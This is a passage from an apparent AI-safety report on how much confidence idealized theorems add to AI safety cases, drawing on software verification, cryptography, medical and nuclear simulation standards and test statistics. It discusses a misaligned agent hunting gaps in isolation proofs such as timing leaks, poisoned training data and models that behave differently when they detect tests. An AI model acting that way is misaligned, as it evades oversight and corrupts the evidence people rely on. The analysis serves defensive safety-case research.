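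In other projects, AI writes the proofs, and people's work is shifting to the models and specifications behind them. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to verify the library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor models. People have to review those lines because the checker won't detect errors in them. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used AI agents to write proofs about a compression library over 1,595 sessions, but people kept control of the models and specifications.

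AI can write specifications too, but less reliably. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, collect several examples. In one, someone asked an AI to translate the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean (the correct value is 45). The AI declared *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In a separate study, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications.

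The same problem can affect theorems about neural networks, as Zhu found when Lean accepted a theorem about wide networks even though its assumptions can't all be true. As AI makes such theorems easier to prove, developers will probably be able to cite many more of them. Someone reviewing a safety case should ask for at least one concrete example that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions, which would rule out theorems whose assumptions contradict each other.

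### How far the comparison goes

Engineers verify the code that runs, or source code they can connect to it step by step, and their assumptions mostly concern what surrounds that code. A kernel-regime theorem, by contrast, describes a neural network that trains differently from the one the developer deploys, so its main assumptions are false of the deployed network.

A closer comparison is a proof about an algorithm that someone else then implements. Raft and Paxos, two methods for keeping servers consistent, were published with proofs. In Fonseca and colleagues' sample, three unverified systems based on these methods had 11 protocol bugs in a year. Antithesis' post *finding bugs in raft implementations* argues that such proofs are still a good starting point, and that programs written without them would have far more bugs. This evidence supports using idealized theory to guide design, but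 not as assurance that the finished program is correct.

Even this comparison makes kernel theorems look better than they should. Programmers who implement Raft are trying to follow it and can fix their code if they find a difference. Developers of frontier models leave the kernel regime because feature learning makes their models better. They could force a model to stay closer to the theory, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to do with a penalty, but this would make the model less accurate.

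It also matters where the false assumptions are. Fonseca and colleagues could concentrate on a few hundred lines where verified and unverified code met. In a neural network, the assumption of a nearly constant kernel is about how all the weights change together during training, so testers can't set aside one part of the network as proved and concentrate on the rest.

The developer also can't always do what seL4's developers did about timing and limit the claim to what the model covers. A kernel theorem limited in that way would apply only to networks nobody deploys. But neural networks have one advantage over software, because the difference between a network and its idealized version may be a small number, while a software bug often breaks a guarantee completely. If a developer can prove or measure an upper limit on that difference for the inputs that matter, they can add it to the bound.

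That step would serve the same purpose as aviation's check that a property of the source code still holds in the machine code. Without it, a kernel theorem should not replace any test of the deployed model. "Known, understood, and justified" is a good standard for AI safety cases too, and an assumption known to be false can't meet it. The developer has to justify a weaker assumption, such as a limit on how much the kernel changes, and show that the conclusion follows from it.

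AI developers could also borrow negative testing from software verification. Before measuring how closely a real model follows a kernel theorem, a developer could train a network that is clearly outside the kernel regime and check that the measurements detect this. If they don't, a good result on the real model is only weak evidence that it follows the theorem.

Software verification can support an AI safety case more directly by covering the ordinary programs around a model. In Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch, for example, the company could verify the software that isolates the datacenter and resets it after each run. The proof would cover code that actually runs, and engineers already know how to test the kind of assumptions it would rely on. Those assumptions would deserve extra scrutiny, because a misaligned agent might look for gaps the proof leaves out, such as timing leaks. The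 proof would also cover only how the agent can reach the outside world, so it wouldn't rule out false results in the papers the agent is supposed to send.

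## How cryptography and engineering simulation admit idealised models

Cryptographers and simulation engineers regularly rely on models they know to be false, so their experience is more relevant to kernel theorems than experience with verified software is. Cryptographers design against attackers, as AI developers must, but they disagree about how much an idealized proof is worth. Engineers in medicine and nuclear power have agreed on rules for using idealized models, though mostly for systems that nobody is trying to fool.

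### Treating a hash function as random

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string, such as one of 256 bits. Anyone can run it, but nobody should be able to find a message whose hash is, say, all zeros. Proving this for a real hash function such as SHA-256 is beyond current mathematics.

In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed the random oracle model as a way around the problem. In a proof, the designer replaces the hash function with an imaginary oracle that everyone, including the attacker, can query. The oracle answers each new message with a fresh random string and gives the same answer if the message is sent again. After proving the scheme secure, the designer replaces the oracle with a real hash function and hopes the scheme stays secure.

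The proofs are simple because an attacker can learn about the oracle only by querying it. Each query has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of returning all zeros, so an attacker who makes 2⁸⁰ queries finds an all-zero output with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶. But a real hash function, unlike a random oracle, has short, public code that an attacker can study and run inside other programs.

### A scheme that no hash function makes safe

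*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) showed that a scheme that is secure with a random oracle can be insecure when a real hash function replaces the oracle. In the paper's simplest example, the designer picks a hash function *f* and builds a scheme in which a user sends a message *m* to the oracle and publishes a secret if the answer equals *f(m)*. The user almost never publishes the secret when the oracle is random, but always does if the designer then uses *f* as the real hash function.

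The designer could try to avoid this by finishing the scheme first and then picking a hash function at random from a large family. The function's description *s* has to be public so that people can run it. Canetti and colleagues' main counterexample defeats this precaution too. Roughly, the scheme treats every incoming message as the description of a hash function, runs that function on the message itself, and reveals the secret key if the result matches the oracle's output.

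1. With a random oracle, each message has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing a match.
2. With the real hash function, the attacker sends *s* as the message. Both calculations then give *fₛ(s)*, so they always match.

Some hash functions might be too slow for the scheme to run on every message, so in the full version the attacker supplies a short proof of the result, and the scheme can check that proof quickly.

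Nobody would build such a scheme on purpose, but the same trick can modify practically any scheme that is secure in the model so that it stays just as secure there but becomes insecure with every real hash function. The counterexample refuted the belief, held by many cryptographers, that a random oracle proof at least rules out structural flaws, so that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

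Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their result implied and published separate conclusions. Canetti called the model a bad abstraction because a scheme can be secure in it and still have no secure implementation. He contrasted it with models that leave out the operating system and the network, where a secure protocol does have some secure implementation. Goldreich accepted the model only as a sanity check. He thought a scheme that fails the check should be dropped, but that passing proves nothing about the scheme's implementation. Halevi considered the model a useful engineering tool and preferred standards built on schemes with such proofs, because the proofs eliminate a broad class of attacks. Goldreich's position is close to the skeptical view of idealized theorems in AI safety, and Halevi's is close to the view that a theorem should be one part of the argument.

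### Why designers kept using it

For more than two decades, experience supported Halevi's view. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) criticize many kinds of security proof but defend this kind. They argue that researchers had found failures only in contrived schemes that violate obvious cryptographic principles.

Avoiding the random oracle model can also make a scheme worse. By the end of 2018, 300 articles had "without random oracles" in their titles. In one signature scheme proved secure without them, Bob's public key is a pair of numbers (*n*, *t*), and his signature *s* on a message with hash *h* is valid if *sʰ* leaves remainder *t* when divided by *n*. To claim Bob's signature, an attacker picks any other number *n′*, calculates the remainder *t′* of *sʰ* divided by *n′*, and publishes (*n′*, *t′*) as their own key. Bob's signature is then also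 valid under the attacker's key. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent, whose security proof needs a random oracle, resist this attack.

Koblitz and Menezes are more worried about the generic group model, which treats elements of a mathematical group as labels with no structure. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell used a similar abstraction to prove the security of a Bluetooth pairing method. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate. They then each display a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the two match. In the proof, this number depended on both coordinates, but in the real protocol it depended only on *x*. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could change both *y* coordinates to zero. The displayed numbers still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key the attacker knew.

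Koblitz and Menezes think random oracles have a better record because a well-designed hash function has no visible structure for an attacker to exploit, while points on a curve have some. By that standard, the kernel regime is a risky idealization because it leaves out feature learning, and learned features are a kind of structure that an attacker might influence.

### A false proof from a realistic system

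Some blockchains use proof systems to show that a program produced a certain output, so that not everyone has to run it. In the interactive form, the prover commits to a claim, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover answers it. If the claim is false, the prover can answer almost none of the possible challenges. The Fiat-Shamir transformation removes the interaction by using a hash of the prover's own messages as the challenge. Suppose a prover with a false claim can answer only one challenge in 2¹²⁸. If the hash is modelled as a random oracle, a cheater who tries 2⁶⁰ different commitments succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁸.

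In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a popular proof system that uses this transformation. The attacker writes a program that contains the code of the hash function. The program calculates the challenge that its own proof will face and sets its values so that a false claim passes that challenge. The attack works for any hash function, but not against a random oracle, which has no code to copy. The attacker can also start from any honest program and build one that always gives the same outputs but allows false proofs, so tests of the program's behavior wouldn't reveal the problem.

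Commentators differ on how much this matters. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, warns that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but doesn't expect practical attacks, because the circumstances are still "highly contrived".

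The proof system is not contrived, but the attacker has to supply the program. A company that proves the output of one program it wrote itself is therefore much safer than a network that accepts programs from strangers. A designer can also limit programs to ones too simple to calculate the hash. Because of the attack, the security argument now also has to assume that the program can't predict its own challenge. Random oracle proofs omit this assumption because the oracle satisfies it automatically.

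Halevi had suggested in 1998 that the model's success might be a mirage. Random oracle proofs rule out the attacks that are easiest to find, so the remaining ones could take a long time to appear. This is roughly what happened with this proof system.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes began publishing their criticisms of security proofs in 2004. They accept that proofs force designers to be precise, and that ruling out some kinds of attack lets testers concentrate on others. But they would rather call a security proof an "argument", because non-specialists take "proof" to mean certainty and may stop looking for problems.

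Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that attackers make rigorous proof more necessary, because they act after the designer has finished and look for situations the designer did not foresee. Krawczyk added in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* (2007) that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks are infeasible. Koblitz and Menezes quote the security researchers Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, who responded that a proof can't show this either, because it covers a mathematical system and people use real ones. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they fit its model, but only evidence from outside the proof can show whether the model has left out something an attacker could use.

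Both sides cite HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on secret keys. Krawczyk designed it after he tried to prove that an earlier protocol, MQV, was secure and found weaknesses. He made HMQV faster than MQV and dropped a check on public keys that seemed unnecessary under the new proof. Menezes then found a gap in that proof. According to Koblitz and Menezes, some versions of HMQV were open to the attack that the check had prevented. Krawczyk says that the core protocol needed no change and that one extra test fixed the affected variants. On either account, a designer removed a safety margin because of a proof that had a gap, and an AI developer who drops a test because of a new theorem takes the same kind of risk.

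The two sides swap positions on random oracles. Koblitz and Menezes consider them fairly harmless, while Goldreich would abolish the random oracle model because people treat a sanity check as a measure of security. Goldreich also warns against dismissing counterexamples as contrived. Cryptographers once thought it unrealistic that an attacker could get any messages they chose decrypted, but such attacks later harmed real systems. The 2025 attack supports this warning because it showed that a supposedly artificial kind of failure affects a system people use.

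Barak (2007), in another letter to the editor of the *Notices of the AMS*, writes that a security theorem can be weak in its statement, its assumptions or its proof. The same three weak spots matter in a safety case. Barak thinks getting the statement right is inherently difficult in cryptography, because researchers can easily misjudge what attackers can do.

### Loose bounds at real key sizes

Most security proofs show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a hard mathematical problem. The conversion costs extra work. Suppose the attacker takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *ε*, and the resulting method for the hard problem takes time *T′* and succeeds with probability *ε′*. Then:

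*tightness gap = T′ε / Tε′*

If the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the gap is 2⁴⁰, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes about 2⁸⁸ steps. A designer who wants a guarantee of 2¹²⁸ has to use larger keys, which make the scheme slower. Koblitz and Menezes say that standards bodies generally ignore the gap. Their examples include:

| Scheme | What people inferred | At realistic sizes |
|---|---|---|
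| Blum-Blum-Shub random number generator, 768-bit modulus | Nine secure bits per step | One proof covers only attackers with a negative amount of time |
| Lattice-based encryption | As hard to break as the hardest cases of a lattice problem | A gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ in one step of the argument |
| MQDSS signatures | An attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps | Researchers found an attack that takes 2⁹⁵ |

Only the last row describes an actual attack. It takes about 8.6 billion times less work than the designers intended, but it does not contradict their asymptotic proof, which covered only what happens as keys grow without limit. The schemes in the other two rows may well be secure, but the proofs don't establish it.

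Goldreich largely agrees on this point. He says a more accurate theory would state explicit limits on time and other resources, and that people who think cryptographic theory can't state such limits have misunderstood it.

A large gap may mean that a better proof exists, that a tight proof needs stronger assumptions, or that the scheme is weaker than it looks. Koblitz and Menezes argue that nobody should dismiss the gap before finding out which of these is true. The same applies to the very large network width that Zhu's theorem requires.

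Researchers can also misjudge the ideal object itself. The designers of the signature scheme XMSS-T assumed that a certain function had no output produced by exactly one input, and thought a random function would have this property. In fact, about 37% of possible outputs of a random function come from exactly one input. Repairing the proof could widen the tightness gap by a factor of about 2⁶⁰. By the time someone noticed, the designers of another scheme, SPHINCS+, had used the flawed result in their own security theorem.

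### How a simulation earns credit

Makers of medical devices use simulations to predict, for example, whether an implant will break. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a way for companies to show the US regulator that such a model deserves trust. It draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, counted nine steps in the FDA's draft, but the main idea is simpler:

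1. State the question of interest, which is the decision that the model will inform.
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will contribute to that decision and what other evidence there will be.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.
4. Set credibility goals to match the risk, collect the evidence, and check whether it meets them.

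Suppose a company makes a hip implant in ten sizes and wants to know whether any of them will break under normal use. It could use a simulation to find the size under the most stress and test that size in a machine. Or it could let the simulation replace machine tests for every size. The model and the possible harm to patients are the same in both cases, but the model has much more influence on the decision in the second, so the company needs much stronger evidence for it. One comparison with a real implant might be enough for the first plan. For the second, the company might have to compare predictions with measurements for several sizes and loads, and estimate the errors in both.

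The standard separates verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which compares the results with reality. The company must also show that the validation experiments resemble the intended use. A proof checker such as Lean can do for a theorem much of what verification does for a simulation, but it provides no validation.

The FDA doesn't require a simulation model to be literally true. Bone isn't a uniform material, but a simulation that treats it as one can still predict the strain on an implant accurately enough for a particular decision.

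The FDA guidance covers physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models. It doesn't apply to standalone AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. An AI developer could still borrow the guidance's method for kernel calculations, because these are mechanistic models of how a network trains.

### Conservative models and best estimates

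Nuclear engineers have two main ways to allow for a model's errors. They can use a conservative analysis, which is deliberately pessimistic, or a best estimate, which is as realistic as possible and may come with a calculated uncertainty. *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, allows either method or a combination of the two.

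If a burst pipe drains coolant from a reactor, US rules generally require the metal around the fuel to stay below about 1,204°C. A conservative analysis might assume more heat from the fuel and fewer working pumps than there would really be. If the calculated temperature still stays below the limit, the real one should too.

For a best estimate, engineers can run a realistic model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. If 59 independent runs all stay below the limit, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such runs would. If fewer than 95% would, the chance of all 59 doing so would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%.

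Nuclear licensing started with conservative methods because engineers had limited computers, too little data, and physical processes that were hard to model. As experiments and software improved, many countries moved toward best estimates with uncertainties, according to D'Auria's *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP* (2010). The UK Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) warns that excessive conservatism is relatively common and can make a safety case larger, more complex and more expensive.

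Whether an assumption is conservative depends on the question. After a pipe bursts, low pressure in the building around the reactor makes the fuel harder to cool, so an engineer calculating the fuel's temperature should assume low pressure, while one checking whether the building can withstand the pressure should assume it is high.

The random oracle model is not conservative, because it assumes the attacker has no access to the hash function's code. In the terms of nuclear safety analysis, it is more like a best estimate without a stated uncertainty.

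### A kernel certificate under these rules

We can apply these rules to QPCert, a method by Gosch and colleagues that uses the kernel regime to certify predictions against poisoned training data. Suppose a company wants to keep web pages with weapon-making instructions out of a language model's training data. It trains a graph network on a few dozen labeled pages to recognize such pages, partly from the links between them. An attacker may have altered some of the labeled pages.

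The question of interest is whether the company can skip human review of a page that the network classifies as harmless. The context of use has to specify the network's design and width, how it is trained, and what the attacker can do. Gosch and colleagues cover changes to the pages' features, so the company would need other evidence about false labels and fake links.

A wrong decision about one page might do little harm among billions of documents, but a rare and detailed set of instructions could matter a great deal. The certificate's influence depends on how the company uses it:

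| Use of the certificate | Influence | Validation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two network designs before testing both | Low | Check that real networks rank the same way under known attacks |
| Deciding which pages people review first | Medium | Compare certified predictions with those of real networks on clean and poisoned data |
| Skipping human review of certified pages | High | Also limit how far a real network can depart from the certificate under any permitted attack |

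For small problems, a developer could check a kernel certificate exhaustively. The companion method by Sabanayagam and colleagues certifies predictions against changed labels. With two classes, 20 labeled examples and at most three changed labels, there are only 1,350 possible poisoned datasets. A developer could train real, finite networks on each dataset, using 59 random sets of starting weights, and see whether any certified prediction fails. This would take about 80,000 short training runs. The check would be strong validation for that problem but much weaker evidence about a larger one.

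The nuclear engineers' sampling method suits the starting weights because they are random. But an attacker chooses the poisoned data, so 59 successes on randomly chosen datasets would be little evidence about the worst one. There are too many possible changes to page features to enumerate, so for these the developer needs a proof or a determined search for the worst dataset.

QPCert is conservative in letting the attacker set each kernel entry separately, but not in replacing the real network with an infinitely wide one, because the real network could be easier to poison. Poisoned pages could change which features the real network learns, and this can't happen in the kernel regime. The developer would have to show that the caution in the first step is large enough to make up for the error in the second.

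The company would therefore have to treat the certificate as a best estimate and add an allowance for the gap between the real and idealized networks. Suppose a determined search finds poisoned datasets that make the real network's output differ from the idealized network's by up to 0.12. The company might set the allowance at 0.2 and send every page certified by a smaller margin to human reviewers. It would still need to justify 0.2, since a better search might find a larger gap. Without published comparisons with finite networks, QPCert could at most help the company choose which network designs to test.

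## How much confidence a conditional theorem adds to test results

A developer who cites a theorem will normally also have test results, so the theorem should be judged by how much it adds to them. That depends on what the tests can show without it.

### The limits of clean tests

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This falls below 5% once *pn* exceeds about 3. After *n* clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that:

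*failure rate < 3/n*

30,000 trials without a failure support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate, and a limit of one in a million takes three million. Higher confidence takes more trials. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) state in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* that a tester needs 4,603 failure-free trials to be 99% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs 6,635 successes. All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure.

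In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied this kind of calculation to flight software. They considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

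One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they are found and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs and found that, for each one, discovering the last bug that had to be removed would take at least 45,000 years.

The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is very hard to establish. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. In an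 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Like the idealized assumptions in AI theorems, the independence assumption leads to an impressively small number, and feasible tests can refute the assumption but can't confirm it at the level of reliability that matters.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument about software in 1993. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, because it depends on the system and the evidence. They disagree with people who cite their argument as a reason to certify systems without demonstrating such rates. They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is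 then whether the test setup is faithful and whether the oracle is right. (In testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a result is correct, and has nothing to do with random oracles.)

With language models, the doubt is even more about how tests are chosen and judged than about how many can be run. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, so testing three million prompts is feasible. But somebody or something has to judge three million answers, and the prompts have to resemble what real users and attackers will send. Butler and Finelli's one hopeful case was a system that acts rarely in use but runs quickly in tests. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. An AI that makes one high-stakes decision a day might qualify, but only if a simulation can reproduce both the decision and its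 consequences.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A theorem can give a bound of one in a billion without any tests. However, *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is the actual risk only if the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

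For a safety theorem, the same reasoning gives:

*failure rate = P(A) × ε + (1 − P(A)) × r*

Here *A* means that the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, *ε* is the theorem's bound, and *r* is the failure rate if *A* is false. Because *ε* is an upper limit, the result is a conservative estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is 90% confident in *A*, the bound is one in a million, and the failure rate is one in 10,000 if *A* is false. The formula gives an estimated failure rate of about 11 in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the 10% chance that *A* is false, so a stronger theorem barely helps. With a bound of one in a billion, the estimate is still about 10 in a million. Raising confidence in *A* to 99% with the original bound reduces it to about 2 in a million.

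If *A* required every idealized assumption to be literally true, *P(A)* would be zero for a kernel theorem about a real network. Ord and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a theory is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is false but adequate for many calculations. *A* could similarly mean that the real network stays close enough to its kernel approximation for the bound to hold. The developer then has to say how close the network must stay, and support this with a proof or measurements.

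Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three:

- The background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
- The model may leave something out even though the theory is fine. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.
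- The calculation may contain a mistake, as the first version of the prover-estimator debate theorem did.

A proof checker deals only with calculation. For theorems about idealized networks, most of the doubt concerns the model.

Nobody has good data for estimating *P(A)*. Ord and colleagues start from retractions of scientific papers. One statistical model suggests that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers don't record how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), Strigini says that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents "are so often wrong".

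A safety analysis for a particle accelerator in New York illustrates the problem. Some people feared that the accelerator could produce a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists argued in about 30 steps that the chance was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the upper bound it was meant to establish.

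The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people would observe this even if most planets had been destroyed. By the time Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake, the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion, so the gap had not hidden a danger, though nobody could have known that in advance.

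### Adding 30,000 clean tests

Tests can reduce the doubt about *A*, provided a false assumption would cause failures the tests can detect. Suppose the developer in the illustration runs 30,000 tests and sees no failures. This result has a 97% chance if *A* is true, but only a 5% chance if *A* is false and the system fails once in 10,000 trials. By Bayes' rule, the doubt about *A* falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the estimated failure rate falls from 11 to 1.6 in a million.

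Now suppose the failures would not show up. They might need a trigger that nobody has tried, or occur only when the model thinks it is in real use. The tests would then be clean whether or not *A* is true, and the estimate stays at about 11 in a million. A developer usually won't know which situation applies, so the result depends on how likely each one is:

| Chance that failures would be visible if *A* is false | Doubt in *A* after 30,000 clean tests | Estimated failures per million |
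|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 5.7% | 6.6 |
| 0% | 10% | 11 |

More tests of the same kind don't solve this. In the second row, ten times as many clean tests would reduce the doubt only from 1.6% to 1.5%, because almost all the remaining doubt is the chance of hidden failures.

Not knowing *r* also matters less if failures are visible. A high *r* would then almost certainly have produced a failure in the tests, and a low *r* adds little risk, so the estimate after 30,000 clean tests stays below 2.4 in a million whatever *r* is. If failures are hidden, clean tests don't rule out any value of *r*, and at *r* = 1% the estimate would be about one in 1,000.

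If failures are visible, seeing exactly one in 30,000 trials would raise the doubt about *A* from 10% to 36%. A system that meets the bound has only a 3% chance of producing that result, compared with 15% for a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials.

A developer can also test *A* directly, for instance by measuring how much a network's kernel changes during training. Suppose the training run would pass this check 95% of the time if *A* is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Passing reduces the probability that *A* is false from 10% to 2.3%, and the estimate from 11 to about 3.3 in a million. The check helps even if the failures are hidden, because it measures the training and not the model's behavior in a test. The developer would still have to estimate the 20% figure, perhaps by negative testing, which means running the check on networks known to violate the assumption.

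### Combining a proof with tests

Safety engineers use the word "legs" for separate lines of argument for the same claim. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant used two legs for the software in its protection system. A former British military standard suggested pairing a logical proof with statistical tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood worked out how much confidence such a pair can add.

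In one example, testing and a formal proof both support the claim that a protection system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The tests would give 90% confidence in the claim if their assumptions were true, but there is a 10% chance that those assumptions are false, for example because the tests don't resemble real use. Testing alone therefore gives 81% confidence. The proof would make the claim certain if the formal specification were right, but there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, so the proof alone gives 90%. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.19 × 0.10, or 1.9%, and testing and proof together give 98.1% confidence.

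Independence is doing much of the work here. If *j* is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false, their formula gives:

*doubt in the claim = 0.01 + 0.9j*

If the proof's assumptions and the tests' assumptions are independent, the probability *j* that both fail is 1%. If *j* is 5%, confidence falls to 94.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, *j* is 10% and confidence is 90%, so the tests add nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence. Engineers who discover that their tests didn't resemble real use have probably misunderstood the system, so their specification may be wrong too.

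For AI, a theorem adds the most confidence to test results when its assumptions have little to do with those behind the tests. Compression bounds add less, because they and ordinary tests both assume that new inputs will resemble the old ones. A certificate against poisoned data adds more, because its most doubtful assumption, that the network behaves like an infinitely wide one, has little to do with whether testers can guess a hidden trigger. The debate theorems fall in between, because they rely on human judges, and the same people may be grading the tests.

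Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this dependence in more detail. Their model describes an expert's beliefs about a system's failure rate, its specification, a proof, an oracle and a set of tests. In one example, the proof and the tests each leave 12% doubt on their own, and together they leave 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%. In another example, a wrong specification and a faulty oracle tend to occur together. The tests alone leave 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof reduces this only to 6.2%. When the two faults are very closely linked, a successful proof can even reduce confidence slightly.

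Tests that find no failures can also reduce confidence. In one case, an expert is 99.6% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. After 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence falls to 67%. The expert had expected about four failures in every 10,000 demands, a rate that would satisfy the claim but should have produced about seven failures in the tests. Seeing none suggests that the test oracle is missing failures, and the probability that it is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert then has less reason to trust the specification as well.

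Littlewood and Wright picked these numbers to produce the effect and take no position on whether it occurs in practice. But their reasoning is sound and applies to AI. If a developer expects a new model to misbehave occasionally and it never does in thousands of tests, the model may be better than expected, or it may have recognized the tests. A theorem that predicts good behavior would make the first explanation more believable, as long as the developer has separate grounds for trusting the theorem's assumptions.

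### Defeaters and residual doubts

The calculations so far reduce everything that could go wrong with a theorem to a single probability. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing safety cases, requires reviewers to examine the argument in detail before they estimate their confidence in it. According to *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then challenge it with defeaters. The developer must either rebut each defeater or show that the risk from it is negligible and accept it as a residual doubt.

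Each step in the argument can have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. Bloomfield and Rushby say these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. A theorem's assumptions belong in sideclaims, where a reviewer can question each one separately. For a kernel theorem, "the network is wide enough for the bound to hold" would be a sideclaim, and a measurement showing that the network's kernel changed a lot during training would be a defeater for it.

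Listing the assumptions also shows how demanding a figure like 90% is. The probability that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is false, however the assumptions are related. A developer who wants at least 90% confidence that all five of a theorem's assumptions hold could get it by being 98% confident in each. With ten assumptions, 99% confidence in each would be enough.

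Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this sum for whole safety cases but no longer do so in general. It makes confidence fall at every level of the argument, so the final figure is always very low. Their new method distinguishes claims that address the same worry in different ways, which can raise confidence, from conditions that all have to hold, which lower it. By this standard, a theorem's assumptions lower confidence in the theorem, but the theorem can raise confidence in a claim that tests also support.

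*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which every claim had to be true. It concludes that developers would find it very hard to be confident enough in even the lowest-level claims, especially those that require judgments about the future, and harder still to be confident enough in a complete case. It suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

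Some engineers object to putting numbers on any of this because the numbers look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), however, argue in *Confidence* that engineers should quantify their confidence in a claim as well as the claim itself. For idealized theorems, the numbers are most useful for comparison. The calculation shows that working on the assumptions can help much more than reducing *ε*, even though nobody knows that *P(A)* is 90%.

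### Models that suspect a test

Tests could miss failures if a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model considers whether it is being tested in 96% of its tests.

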